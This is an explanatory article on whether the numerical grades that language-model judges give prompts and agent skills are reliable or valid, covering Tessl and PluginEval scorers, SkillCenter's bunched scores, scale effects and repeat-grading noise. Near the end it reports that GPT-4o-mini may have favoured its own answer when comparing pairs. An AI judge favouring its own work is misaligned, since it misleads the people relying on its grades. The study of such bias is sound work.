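# Whether the numerical scores that language models give to prompts and agent skills are meaningful

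## What a score of a prompt or skill is, and what would make it meaningful

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People direct these models with written instructions, and many now also ask a model to grade those instructions with a number, such as 7 out of 10 or 82 out of 100. Authors use the grade to decide whether a draft needs more work, public libraries of instructions show it next to each entry, and some tools let a company block any text that scores below a set threshold.

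A prompt is whatever a person or program sends to a model with a request, from one line to several pages of directions. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, is a standing document in a project folder that an AI agent reads whenever it starts work there. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, running programs and editing files. An agent skill is a package of written instructions that the agent loads only when a task calls for it. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual contents as a file called SKILL.md, optional scripts for steps the agent should not improvise, and references and examples. At first the agent sees only a short description, and it opens the rest if the description seems to fit the task. This allows dozens of skills to be available without crowding the model's input. Anyone grading a skill therefore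 has to consider both whether the description will lead the agent to open it at the right moment and whether the instructions help once it does.

### How a judge produces a number

In this field, a judge is a language model asked to grade a text. It receives the text and a rubric, which lists the criteria and usually explains what the marks mean, and it writes a reply. Kevin and colleagues at NVIDIA give their judge the SKILL.md file, any scripts, and the results of some automatic checks, and ask for a mark from 0 to 10 on each of nine criteria. Two of the criteria are whether an agent with no prior context could carry out the instructions and whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the skill. The judge replies in JSON, a format of labelled values that other software can read.

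*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) uses a simpler judge prompt. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reads a task and a set of skills and rates from 1 to 5 how well the skills together cover the task. Each score has an anchor, a written description of what it means. A 5 means the skills cover every step, a 3 means they cover some key aspects but miss significant parts, and a 1 means nothing in them is relevant.

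The model generates the score the same way it generates the rest of its reply. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. Where the score belongs, the likely candidates are digits. If the model has already written out its reasons, they influence which digit is likely. Unless the prompt arranges for it, no step adds up points or looks up the grades of other texts.

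Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks from the model's candidates. Suppose the model, grading a skill, gives the digit 8 a probability of 60 percent, 7 a probability of 30 percent and 9 a probability of 10 percent. At temperature 1 the software draws in those proportions, so ten gradings would produce about six 8s, three 7s and one 9. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, the probability of an 8 rises to 78 percent and that of a 7 falls to 20 percent. At zero, the software always picks the most likely digit, so the reader sees an 8 and can't tell that the model gave 7 a probability of 30 percent.

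### Two scorers in use

The software company Tessl runs a public registry of agent skills. One entry, Tessl's *llm-judge*, contains instructions for scoring other agents' answers from 0 to 10. The registry lists its total score as 71 and its quality as 88 percent, and offers up to 20 more points for running evals, which test what an agent does with the skill.

Tessl's *Check a skill's quality using review* explains that the quality percentage is a weighted average of three parts: fixed checks of the file's format, one judge's grade for the description, and another judge's grade for the body. By Tessl's rough guide, a skill that scores 90 or above conforms well to best practices, one that scores 70 to 89 is good with room for minor improvements, and one that scores lower likely needs work.

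One example is a skill that Tessl wrote for its own reviewer and then had reviewed. Its content received 75 percent, its description 87 and its format checks 100. The two judged parts weigh 40 percent each and the checks 20, so the average is 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 87 + 0.2 × 100 = 84.8, which the registry displays as 85. The skill's total is 68, which is four fifths of 85. If the same rule holds throughout the registry, an untested skill cannot total more than 80, even with a perfect review.

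These percentages are based on eight marks on a scale of 1 to 5, four for the content and four for the description. The content marks here were 3, 5, 4 and 4. They add up to 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, but the registry displays 75, which fits a rule that counts a mark of 1 as zero. Under that rule, changing one mark by one step moves the quality percentage by 2.5 points on average. The registry has displayed both 88 and 90 percent for *llm-judge* at different times. Tessl gives no reason for the change, which could reflect an edit, a new version of the reviewer or a judge that graded differently. The two-point difference is smaller than the average effect of changing a single mark from 4 to 5.

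People use these scores to make decisions. Tessl's software can fail an automatic check on a code change if the score is below a threshold, and an organisation can require a minimum score before a skill becomes available. Tessl also has a command that makes a model rewrite a skill and grade it again, three times by default and ten at most, then keeps the highest-scoring version. If grades vary by chance, keeping the highest score will select for lucky grades as well as better drafts.

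The other scorer, PluginEval, is open source, and its documentation appears in Claude Marketplaces' *Evaluation Methodology*. It combines up to three layers into a score from 0 to 100, with badges from Bronze at 60 to Platinum at 90. The first layer applies fixed rules to the form of the file and makes no model calls. The second makes four calls to Anthropic models. In one, a small model, Haiku, reads the skill's description, writes five requests that should trigger the skill and five that should not, and predicts whether each would trigger it. PluginEval bases the triggering score on those predictions without checking them against what an agent actually does. In the other three calls, a larger model, Sonnet, rates how well the skill works as a self-contained unit, whether its scope is right, and how good its output would be on three tasks that Sonnet makes up. Those three calls include only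 the first 3,000 characters of the file.

PluginEval's third layer does send requests to a model along with the skill's text, but it scores the quality of a reply as its length divided by 500, capped at 1. The developers call both model-based layers experimental and "not validated against human labels". The earlier documentation, which survives in Open Skill Index's *Evaluation Methodology*, described scores averaged over several judges, a statistic for how far the judges agreed, and confidence intervals. The current version runs only one judge and always leaves the fields for the overall confidence interval empty.

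### Reliability, a consistent scale, and validity

Someone who calls such a score meaningful is making at least three claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. The first is that the score is reliable, so the same text gets the same score again. The second is that the scale is consistent, so a 7 stands for the same quality in every text. The third is that the score is valid, which means it measures what its users take it to measure. For a prompt or a skill, validity usually means that texts with higher scores lead to better results.

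A measurement can be reliable without being accurate. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos high is perfectly reliable, because it shows the same figure if you step on it ten times, but that figure is wrong and averaging the ten readings doesn't correct it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, makes the same point with a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Accuracy does require reliability, though, since a scale whose readings vary at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense.

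The faulty bathroom scale still ranks a family correctly by weight. Using it to measure fitness would be a worse mistake, because the readings would be just as repeatable but would still only measure weight. Skill scores can have both faults. A judge can score everything too high, and its scores can reflect how clearly a skill is written when users believe they show how much the skill helps.

Whether a 7 means the same for every text depends partly on the anchors, the descriptions that define the scores. In *llm-judge*, 0 is for empty or off-topic answers, 3 to 5 for partial or vague ones, 6 to 8 for solid ones and 9 to 10 for exceptional ones. The instructions don't define 1 or 2 or distinguish a 6 from an 8. They also require that the same quality always get the same score, but a judge grading one answer at a time has no earlier answers to compare it with. Tessl's reviewer noted that the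 skill lists four qualities to assess and calls for a single number without explaining how to combine them. A judge could follow these instructions and give the same answer a 6 one time and an 8 the next.

A scale with more numbers does not solve this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the judges grade answers from 0 to 100, but the rubric describes only five ranges, such as 61 to 80, so it gives no reason to choose 64 over 78. PluginEval's older rubric file, *Judge Rubrics*, is more specific and matches some scores to sample texts. A description that only names its topic scores 0.30, one that adds a vague occasion for use scores 0.50, one with two specific occasions scores 0.70, and one with four scores 0.90. Even so, according to the file, a new version of the judge model can shift scores on the more subjective criteria by 5 to 10 points out of 100.

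Judges also differ in how they use a scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one judge that uses all five marks of a five-point scale and another that gives only 3, 4 or 5. A 3 is an average grade from the first judge but the lowest grade the second gives. Judges can also differ in severity, which is a steady tendency to mark higher or lower than others. When Kevin and colleagues had three models grade the same 145 skills, the strictest and the most lenient were about 1.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, although they put the skills in largely the same order.

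Rubric marks begin as ordinal, which means they give only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees on a thermometer, equal gaps stand for equal differences. As the Stanford chapter points out, the step from poor to fair need not equal the step from good to excellent. The gap between scores of 80 and 90 therefore need not represent the same difference in quality as the gap between 70 and 80, but averaging several marks assumes that it does. In Tessl's review of its own reviewer, the content lost marks for a closing section that repeated earlier reminders and for the lack of a final check on the output. The formula adds both losses in the same units, though nothing in it establishes that trimming a few reminders would help an agent as much as catching a faulty result.

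Showing that a score is valid requires evidence from outside the score. That evidence is often a set of human ratings, but people, like models, can be impressed by a tidy document. Skills can be tested more directly by having an agent attempt the same tasks with and without the skill. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* notes that a skill can be safe and well documented and "still leave an agent no better off". Tessl states that its review never runs the skill and cannot tell whether it improves what the agent produces. Maple (2026), in *What's new in Tessl*, wrote that reviews and task tests "answer different questions", but the same post announced their merger into one total. A reader who sees only that total cannot tell whether it reflects the review or the task tests.

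### The measures that researchers use

The standard measure of reliability for repeated numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose a judge grades each of many texts several times. The scores will vary because the texts differ, and they will vary again because repeats of the same text differ. The ICC is the share that comes from the texts:

ICC = between-text variance / (between-text variance + within-text variance)

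Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If differences between the texts contribute a variance of 16 and repeated scoring adds 4, the ICC is 16/20, or 0.8. Choi and colleagues interpret a value of 0.7 on a closely related coefficient to mean that 70 percent of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30 percent is error. The ICC depends on the collection of texts as well as the judge. If the repeat variance stays at 4 but the texts are so alike that they contribute only 1, the ICC falls to 1/5, or 0.2. A fairly steady judge can therefore look unreliable when nearly all the skills in a library get about the same score.

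For verdicts such as pass and fail, simple agreement can overstate a judge's reliability. If two unrelated gradings of 100 skills each pass 90, they will still match on about 82 skills by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Chance-corrected agreement measures only the agreement above that level. If the two gradings match on 92 skills, that is 10 of the 18 possible matches above chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It can handle any number of graders and missing grades, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

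Rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the gaps between items. Suppose a judge gives four skills 60, 70, 80 and 90, and agents using them complete 10, 12, 40 and 41 percent of their tasks. The orders match, so Spearman's coefficient is 1, even though the ten-point steps in score correspond to gains of 2, 28 and 1 percentage points. If the top two skills swapped places in the task results, the coefficient would drop to 0.8. Rank correlation is suitable for picking the best of several skills, but it doesn't show whether 80 is a sensible threshold.

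### Two views of the scores

On the sceptical view, a judge's number is plausible text with no scale behind it. The model writes an 8 because decent work tends to get an 8 in the reviews it was trained on. One way to test this is to change which number stands for each verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed rubrics so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, then converted the marks back and counted how often the judge had reached the same verdict as before. Because judges do not fully repeat themselves even at temperature zero, the study also had them grade everything twice with the normal rubric and used that agreement as the baseline. Reversal lowered agreement below the baseline in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave the same mark to 90 percent of a set of summaries when it graded them again with the normal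 rubric, and to 65 percent after the reversal.

The result is evidence against the view that judges work purely from the written anchors, but also against the strongest sceptical view, that they ignore the anchors entirely. A judge that ignored the anchors and kept writing its favourite digits would have agreed with itself only where it gave the middle mark, a 3. Most of the time, gpt-4o-mini followed the rubric to the other end of the scale. People used to five-star reviews would probably slip now and then too.

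*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same university, kept the scale's direction and changed its range. The judge, GPT-5-mini, graded the same answers on a 0–5 scale and on twelve others, some ordinary (0 to 100) and some deliberately odd (0.74 to 1.48). When the grades were converted to a common 100-point scale, 14.2 percent differed from the 0–5 grade by more than 10 points. Some of these differences are probably noise from repeated grading. In the reversal experiment, the same model changed its grade on 17 to 27 percent of items when it graded them again on the same five-point scale, and one step on such a scale is worth at least 20 points out of 100.

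The shifts in the averages are harder to attribute to chance, because random changes mostly cancel over hundreds of answers. On 500 open-ended requests, the mean score, converted to a common scale, was 97.4 when the model used a 0–5 range, 93.3 with 0–100 and 88.3 with 0.3–0.7. Scores were also more sensitive to the range on tasks that call for qualitative judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer. Neither study graded prompts or skills, but grading a skill is closer to the qualitative tasks. The range also seems to affect how well scores agree with people's judgements. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement was highest on a 0–5 scale.

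Those who defend the scores can concede most of this and still claim that judges track quality well enough to rank texts and catch the poor ones, which does not require the digits to have a fixed meaning. In an example from Kevin and colleagues, the instruction "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a fixed rule that looks for vocabulary about errors, but a judge can mark it down because it never specifies what the agent should do. The literature review in *SkillEval* (2026) reports that strong judges agree closely with people on dialogue and other text, but that judges of code can change their scores after surface edits that do not affect the program's behaviour.

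*SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of how well agents carry out skills, provides some of the best figures on this side. Agreement was about 0.90 both between two runs of its judge and between the first run and human graders. For agents working with a skill, the judge marked 52 percent of 50 tasks as complete in the first run and 56 percent in the second, while the human graders marked 54 percent. However, the judge was grading the agents' work on specific tasks. Checking a finished job against its requirements is probably easier than reading a set of instructions and predicting how much they will help.

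How much the disagreement matters depends on how the scores are used. An author who wants to know which of two drafts is vaguer needs only their order, and the evidence from the 145 skills suggests that different judges largely agree on order. But a company that blocks everything below 7 out of 10 needs scores that are consistent across judges. The strictest and most lenient judges are 1.5 points apart, so many skills near the cutoff would pass or fail depending on which model graded them.

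## A library in which 82 percent of skills scored four out of five

A cutoff can only sort texts whose scores differ. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *SkillCenter* what they believe is the largest open library of agent skills, with 216,938 entries. An automated pipeline wrote 114,565 of them from journal articles, preprints, software repositories, web pages and forum answers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gave each of those a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.91, and about 82.1 percent of these skills scored 4. The other 102,373 entries came ready-made from public repositories and a community marketplace and have no score on this scale.

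| Source of the skill | Skills | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 86,594 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 85.7% | 1.8% |
| GitHub repositories | 20,071 | 1.0% | 13.4% | 69.5% | 16.1% |
| Preprints | 3,608 | 0.6% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | 3,130 | 1.1% | 22.1% | 76.6% | 0.2% |
| Forum answers | 1,162 | 3.2% | 24.3% | 69.4% | 3.1% |

### The publishing gate and the rubric

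GPT-5.2 performs nearly every step in this pipeline. It first reads an excerpt of the source and rejects spam, pure opinion and anything with no steps to follow, but lets doubtful sources through. It then writes the skill using a template with fixed sections such as Steps and Verification, reviews its draft and lists improvements. It rewrites the draft up to three times, stopping once the draft has no structural faults and includes every listed improvement.

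To be published, a finished skill must score at least 3, have an acceptable licence, copy less than 35 percent of its text word for word from the source, and contain the placeholder "not provided" fewer than 15 times. The score requirement removes about 3 percent of the skills. Another 302 skills with scores of 1 or 2 are still in the library because they date from early runs, before the publication requirements were fully enforced.

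Under the rubric, the judge combines four qualities into one score: clarity, accuracy, whether an agent can apply the skill directly, and whether quotations from the source support its claims. A 5 is complete, correct, directly usable and fully supported, a 4 is "solid and usable; minor gaps in detail or evidence", and a 3 has notable gaps or vague steps. These definitions probably cause some of the bunching at 4, because almost any competent document has a minor gap somewhere, and a skill with a gap in any of the four qualities can't score a 5.

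Sha and colleagues treat the scores as an internal check and report no human ratings to compare them with. Most technical domains averaged between about 4.0 and 4.2, and they "do not read the ordering among them as meaningful". They regard only a residual category called "other", which averaged 3.39, as clearly separate.

Sha and colleagues are right to be cautious about the ordering, because it is unclear why the scores differ. Developer tools averaged 4.21 over 2,243 skills and programming averaged 4.15 over 4,071. With that many skills, the luck of which ones were included would typically move the gap by only about 0.015, so GPT-5.2 did score developer tools higher. But skills from GitHub received a 5 about nine times as often as skills from journals, and Sha and colleagues suggest that the scoring favours the direct, practical style of a repository's introductory file. Elsewhere they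 treat the ordering as meaningful, crediting the high average for developer tools to the thorough documentation that companies such as Microsoft and Docker write.

### What bunching does to agreement figures

If two judges ignored the skills and drew scores at random in the library's proportions, both would give a skill a 4 in 67 percent of cases (0.821 × 0.821). Matching 3s and 5s would bring their total agreement to about 69 percent. A judge that gave every skill a 4 without reading it would match 82 percent of the existing scores.

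High agreement between repeat gradings is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable. If someone graded the library again and 80 percent of the scores stayed the same, chance-corrected agreement would be only (0.80 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.35, where 0.69 is the agreement expected by chance. For it to reach 0.8, the two gradings would have to match on 94 percent of the skills.

Bunching also lowers the ICC, because the scores in this library have a variance of only about 0.18. If a second grading moved one skill in ten by one point, the noise variance would be 0.05 and the ICC would be 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. If the skills were spread evenly over the five scores, the same noise would give an ICC of about 0.98.

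The 69 percent figure is also the chance that two randomly chosen skills have the same score. In the design that Sha and colleagues describe, an agent searches the library and loads the highest-scoring relevant skills, but most of the time it cannot use the score to choose between two candidates.

Removing defective skills is a more realistic use of the scores, since the gate rejects skills that score 2 or lower and most skills scored 4. One skill that scored 2 came from a repository with a single piece of code and no explanation. It had a vague background section, listed its inputs as "not provided", and restated the code line by line as its steps. A skill that scored 5 came from a well-documented repository for automated security reviews, and it had eight numbered steps and a way to check the result. The difference in quality is obvious, but without human ratings nobody knows how many of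 the rejected 3 percent were as bad as the first skill, or how many bad skills got a 4.

### Whether the skills really are alike

The scores may peak at four because most of these skills really are about equally good. The way they were produced should make them similar. A filter rejected the worst sources, then one model wrote all the skills to a few templates and revised them until they met the same structural checks. Three quarters of the skills came from journal articles.

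The publishing gate can't have caused the cluster of 4s. If it removes 3 percent of the skills, then about 80 percent of them scored 4 before it was applied. The earlier filtering and rewriting could have evened out the quality, but the published figures don't include scores from before those steps.

Sha and colleagues attribute the concentration of fours to the scorer, because 4 is by far the most common score for every type of source. That argument is weaker than it looks, since skills from every type of source also came from the same model and went through similar revision, which could have made them similar in quality. Their check for duplicates doesn't settle the question, because it shows only that almost no skills from the pipeline share most of their wording, and differently worded skills can still be equally good.

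Better evidence comes from texts known to differ. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judge models scored each answer separately. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, one of the better judges, gave both answers the same score in 42.5 percent of pairs. InternLM2.5, a smaller model, did so in 69 percent. On a 1–10 scale, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8. These were chat answers, not skills, and GPT-4's preferences are not a definitive measure of quality, but the results show that judges cluster their scores even when another model prefers one answer.

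Scores can also cluster at one value because the graded work merits that score. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers from 0 to 5, it gave 78.9 percent of them a 5. Many of those answers were correct solutions to mathematics and science problems, so they deserved full marks.

Both causes are probably at work in SkillCenter, and the scores alone cannot separate them. If people comparing pairs of skills that both scored 4 regularly agreed on which was better, the skills would not be alike. Sha and colleagues plan to have experts rate 2,000 skills, which could also show whether the skills are alike.

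Skills with similar rubric scores can still differ in how much they help. Sha and colleagues wrote 18 tasks that each required details found in one particular research skill, such as a dose or a sample size. Four models solved none of the tasks unaided and between 61 and 78 percent with the right skill. On ordinary programming and data tasks, skills chosen by keyword search helped no more than irrelevant skills of similar length. How much a skill helped depended on whether it contained something the model did not already know, and the rubric has no criterion for that. The study does not compare results for skills with different scores.

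### What anchors do

Without an anchor, a judge model has to infer what each number means, and it relies on patterns from other scales. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for scores between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, apparently because 7 is a more familiar stopping point than 7.2. A 7.0 converts to only 80 on a 100-point scale, so answers the model judged excellent lost 20 points.

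Adding one sentence that told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer fixed most of this for mathematics problems. The share of scores more than 10 points away from the normal 0–5 result fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent, while listing the permitted scores lowered it only to 25.4 percent. The added sentence helped much less on open-ended requests, where the share fell from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. A correct solution is easy to recognise, but "excellent" is open to interpretation when a judge grades advice or prose, and grading a skill is closer to that.

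Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the anchors along with the scale and the model. They had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 more for toxicity, using three prompts of increasing length and four scales, and compared the scores with averages from 10 to 15 people. The longest prompt described every anchor point and included scored examples. It made no difference for sentiment, where agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) was already 0.96 with the shortest prompt. For toxicity, which is more subjective, agreement rose from 0.91 to 0.94. The longest prompt also told the judge to reason step by step, so the anchors may account for only part of this increase.

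In the same study, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, measured on a 1–7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models took zero to mean "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The longer prompts reduced this error.

Word labels do not guarantee consistency either. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) had five models grade the same answers on several scales for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 better than they matched five labels running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yes-or-no verdicts matched the 1–10 scores poorly for every quality. Longer definitions of the quality generally made repeated scores more consistent, though with no clear pattern. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and small models,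 which are far weaker than current judges.

Newer models still show the problem when the criteria are loose. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, six models graded the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement across the three scales, averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for open-ended chat answers.

### Whether finer scales add information

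A judge may use only a few of the numbers on its scale, so a score out of 100 is not necessarily more precise than a score out of five. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai bar-exam answers on a scale with half-point steps and gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5. Another grader's scores for the same answers ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it lost the detail when it turned its analysis into a number.

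When the twelve judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues moved from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale, they tied less often. If the finer scale carried real information, most of the newly decided pairs should match GPT-4's preference. For the large Llama model, decisions that agreed with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 percentage points and those that disagreed rose by 4.3, a clear gain. For InternLM2.5, the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, no better than chance. Across all twelve judges, about 53 percent of the added decisions agreed with GPT-4, compared with 72 percent of the decisions the judges had already made on the five-point scale.

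Vaugrante and Hagendorff, testing newer models, report a better result for fine scales. Measured on a 1–7 scale, judges missed the human average by 0.44 points when they used the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, and by 0.55 when they used the two coarser ones. Some of that gain comes from rounding, because the average of ten people's ratings can be 4.4, but a judge restricted to whole numbers has to answer 4 or 5. Even a perfect judge would miss by about a quarter of a point that way. The problem with the −3 to 3 scale also worsens the result for the coarser pair.

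*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* avoids the rounding problem because people and models could use fractions on every scale. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Precision doesn't easily explain this order, since the finest scale came second and the middle one last. The order also varied by type of material, with 0–10 doing best for chat answers. Each type had only 25 items in this comparison, so small differences may not hold up in a larger sample.

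Some developers choose the scale on which judges agree most. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories about their users, compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points on 30 samples with three judges. The judges gave identical scores most often on the 5-point rubric. Identical scores are more likely when there are fewer options, just as they are when scores bunch together, so that result alone would not favour the shorter scale. The 5-point rubric also had the lowest variance after adjustment for scale length, which is better evidence, but the sample was very small.

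Girrbach and colleagues also got finer scores without a longer scale, by multiplying each possible digit by the probability the judge model gave it and adding the results. Suppose the judge gives one skill a 90 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 5, and another a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 3. Both would normally be scored 4, but their weighted scores are 4.1 and 3.6. In tests on pairs of answers, this and a similar method matched or beat the 1–10 scale for most judges, by up to 5 percentage points on average. The probabilities therefore contained distinctions that were lost in the single digit. The same method might separate some of SkillCenter's 4s, although nobody has published such a test.

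### How many scores a judge's mark leaves open

Gupta and Kumar asked which scores people might have given a text that a language model judge marked 4 (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026). They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a judge's past errors to produce a set of plausible scores. Three people had already rated 240 summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency with the article. Four judges rated the same summaries using a scale that described scores in only a word or two, from "very poor" to "excellent".

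For each judge and each criterion, the method works as follows:

1. Split the summaries at random into two halves of 120.
2. In the first half, find the distance between the judge's score and the average human score, rounded to a whole number.
3. Sort the 120 distances from smallest to largest and take the 109th, which is 0.9 × 121 rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each summary in the second half, keep every score from 1 to 5 that lies within q of the judge's score.

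A mark of 4 gives the set 3, 4 and 5 if q is 1, and the set 2, 3, 4 and 5 if q is 2. As long as the two halves are alike, the set will contain the human score at least 90 percent of the time on average. Gupta and Kumar repeated the procedure over 20 random splits.

On average, the sets contained about 3.0 of the five possible scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and consistency, so the sets for the last two excluded almost nothing. Even sets as small as those for relevance would not help much with SkillCenter. If q were 1 there, a mark of 4 would leave 3, 4 and 5 as possible scores, and those are all the scores the gate allows through.

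The sets measure how far a judge's scores are from human scores, not whether the judge gives the same score each time. The method does not correct for severity, so a judge that always scored two points too low would have wide sets. Severity could explain part of the fluency result. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so there was little variation for a judge to detect, and a consistently harsh judge would have been far from the human score nearly every time.

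Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of the set to flag individual texts whose scores may be unreliable. This is less convincing, because for a given judge and criterion the size depends only on the score. With q at 2, a score of 3 always leaves five possible scores and a score of 5 always leaves three, whatever the text. Larger sets did go with larger errors across all the data (rank correlation 0.58), but within single criteria the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from some criteria being harder to score than others.

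### Grading one text at a time

SkillCenter's judge scored each skill without seeing any others, so its standard had to come from the rubric or its training. Girrbach and colleagues think scoring answers one at a time is why scores gather near the top, since most answers look good in isolation.

Giving a judge something to compare with can make a large difference to its scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges used a five-point scale to score answers already known to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, they gave the right answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When they could see it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. A skill has no single correct version, so the nearest equivalent would be a few sample skills with agreed scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt included scored examples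 for toxicity, which helped less.

Judges can also compare two texts. Gupta and Kumar had their judges choose the better summary from every pair of the eight written for each article, then looked for cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of groups of three summaries, but the judges produced them in only 0.8 to 4.1 percent, depending on the judge and the criterion. Between a third and two thirds of articles had at least one cycle, because eight summaries form 56 groups of three and even a rare inconsistency appears in many articles. Similar comparisons could rank many of the roughly 94,000 SkillCenter skills that scored 4, though the ranking would not show whether the best of them was worth loading.

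## The same text graded again and again

SkillCenter's judge graded each skill once, so nobody knows how many of the skills it gave a 4 would get a 4 again. Researchers can test a judge's consistency by having it grade the same text many times under the same settings and measuring how much the scores vary. They have done this mostly with answers, summaries and exam papers. Some judges nearly always give the same verdict, while others change a large share of their verdicts.

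### Fifty scores for each answer

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge answers to 29 tasks from ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each task had two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. Both judges ran at the default temperature of 1. Each judge scored every answer separately 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. It also compared the two answers to each task 50 times, picking the better one or declaring a tie. The main experiment took 8,700 calls.

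The intraclass correlation of the repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Noise therefore made up about 42 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23 percent in GPT-4.1-mini's.

Yagubyan also pooled the two judges' scores and found that 55.3 percent of the variance lay between questions and 44.7 percent within them. Yagubyan calls the 44.7 percent noise, but that estimate is probably too high, because repeat noise alone should account for only 23 to 42 percent of the pooled variance. The figure seems to include something else, perhaps the steady difference between the two judges or between the two answers to a question.

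### An 8 against a 9

The variance within questions was 0.359, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. For comparison, a judge that gave the same text an 8 half the time and a 9 the other half would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two gradings of that text would differ half the time, and two equally good texts could get an 8 and a 9 in either order.

Yagubyan puts the 95 percent margin of error for one score at plus or minus 1.2 points, so a text that scores 8 could have a long-run average anywhere from 6.8 to 9.2. The margin on the gap between two scores is wider, about 1.7 points, because both scores contain noise. Even if half of the 0.359 variance came from something other than repeat noise, the margin on the gap would still be about 1.2 points. A single 9 is therefore weak evidence that a text is better than one with a single 8, while a gap of three points would be hard to attribute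 to chance.

The ICC values partly reflect Yagubyan's deliberate choice of strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. If the answers had varied in quality by a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have given an ICC of about 0.92. A skill library where most entries score 4 out of 5 resembles Yagubyan's set more than the varied one.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of the same problem with a different coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria separates good answers from bad. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 0.5231 on error-free verdicts about the same answers. A reader who took 0.52 as a measure of Haiku's reliability would have thought it a poor judge, even though a perfect judge would have received almost the same score.

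The margin of error may also be larger for middling texts than for these. A judge that usually gives an answer a 9 or 10 has little room to go higher, which limits how much its scores can spread.

### Choosing the better of two

The comparisons were steady for some questions and close to random for others. Yagubyan measured this with a flip rate, the share of the 50 trials that differed from the most common outcome. The mean was 13.6 percent, but the median was 4 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20 percent. The highest was 56 percent, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome.

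Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one comparison in seven would change on a rerun. The true figure is higher, because the earlier run may also have gone against the majority. If 86 percent of trials favour one answer, two separate trials will both favour it 74 percent of the time and both go against it 2 percent of the time, so they will disagree 24 percent of the time. The average over all 29 questions would be slightly lower, since the flips are concentrated in about half of them.

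The flip rate combines random variation with position bias. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict when the order changed. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes to A's position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own work.

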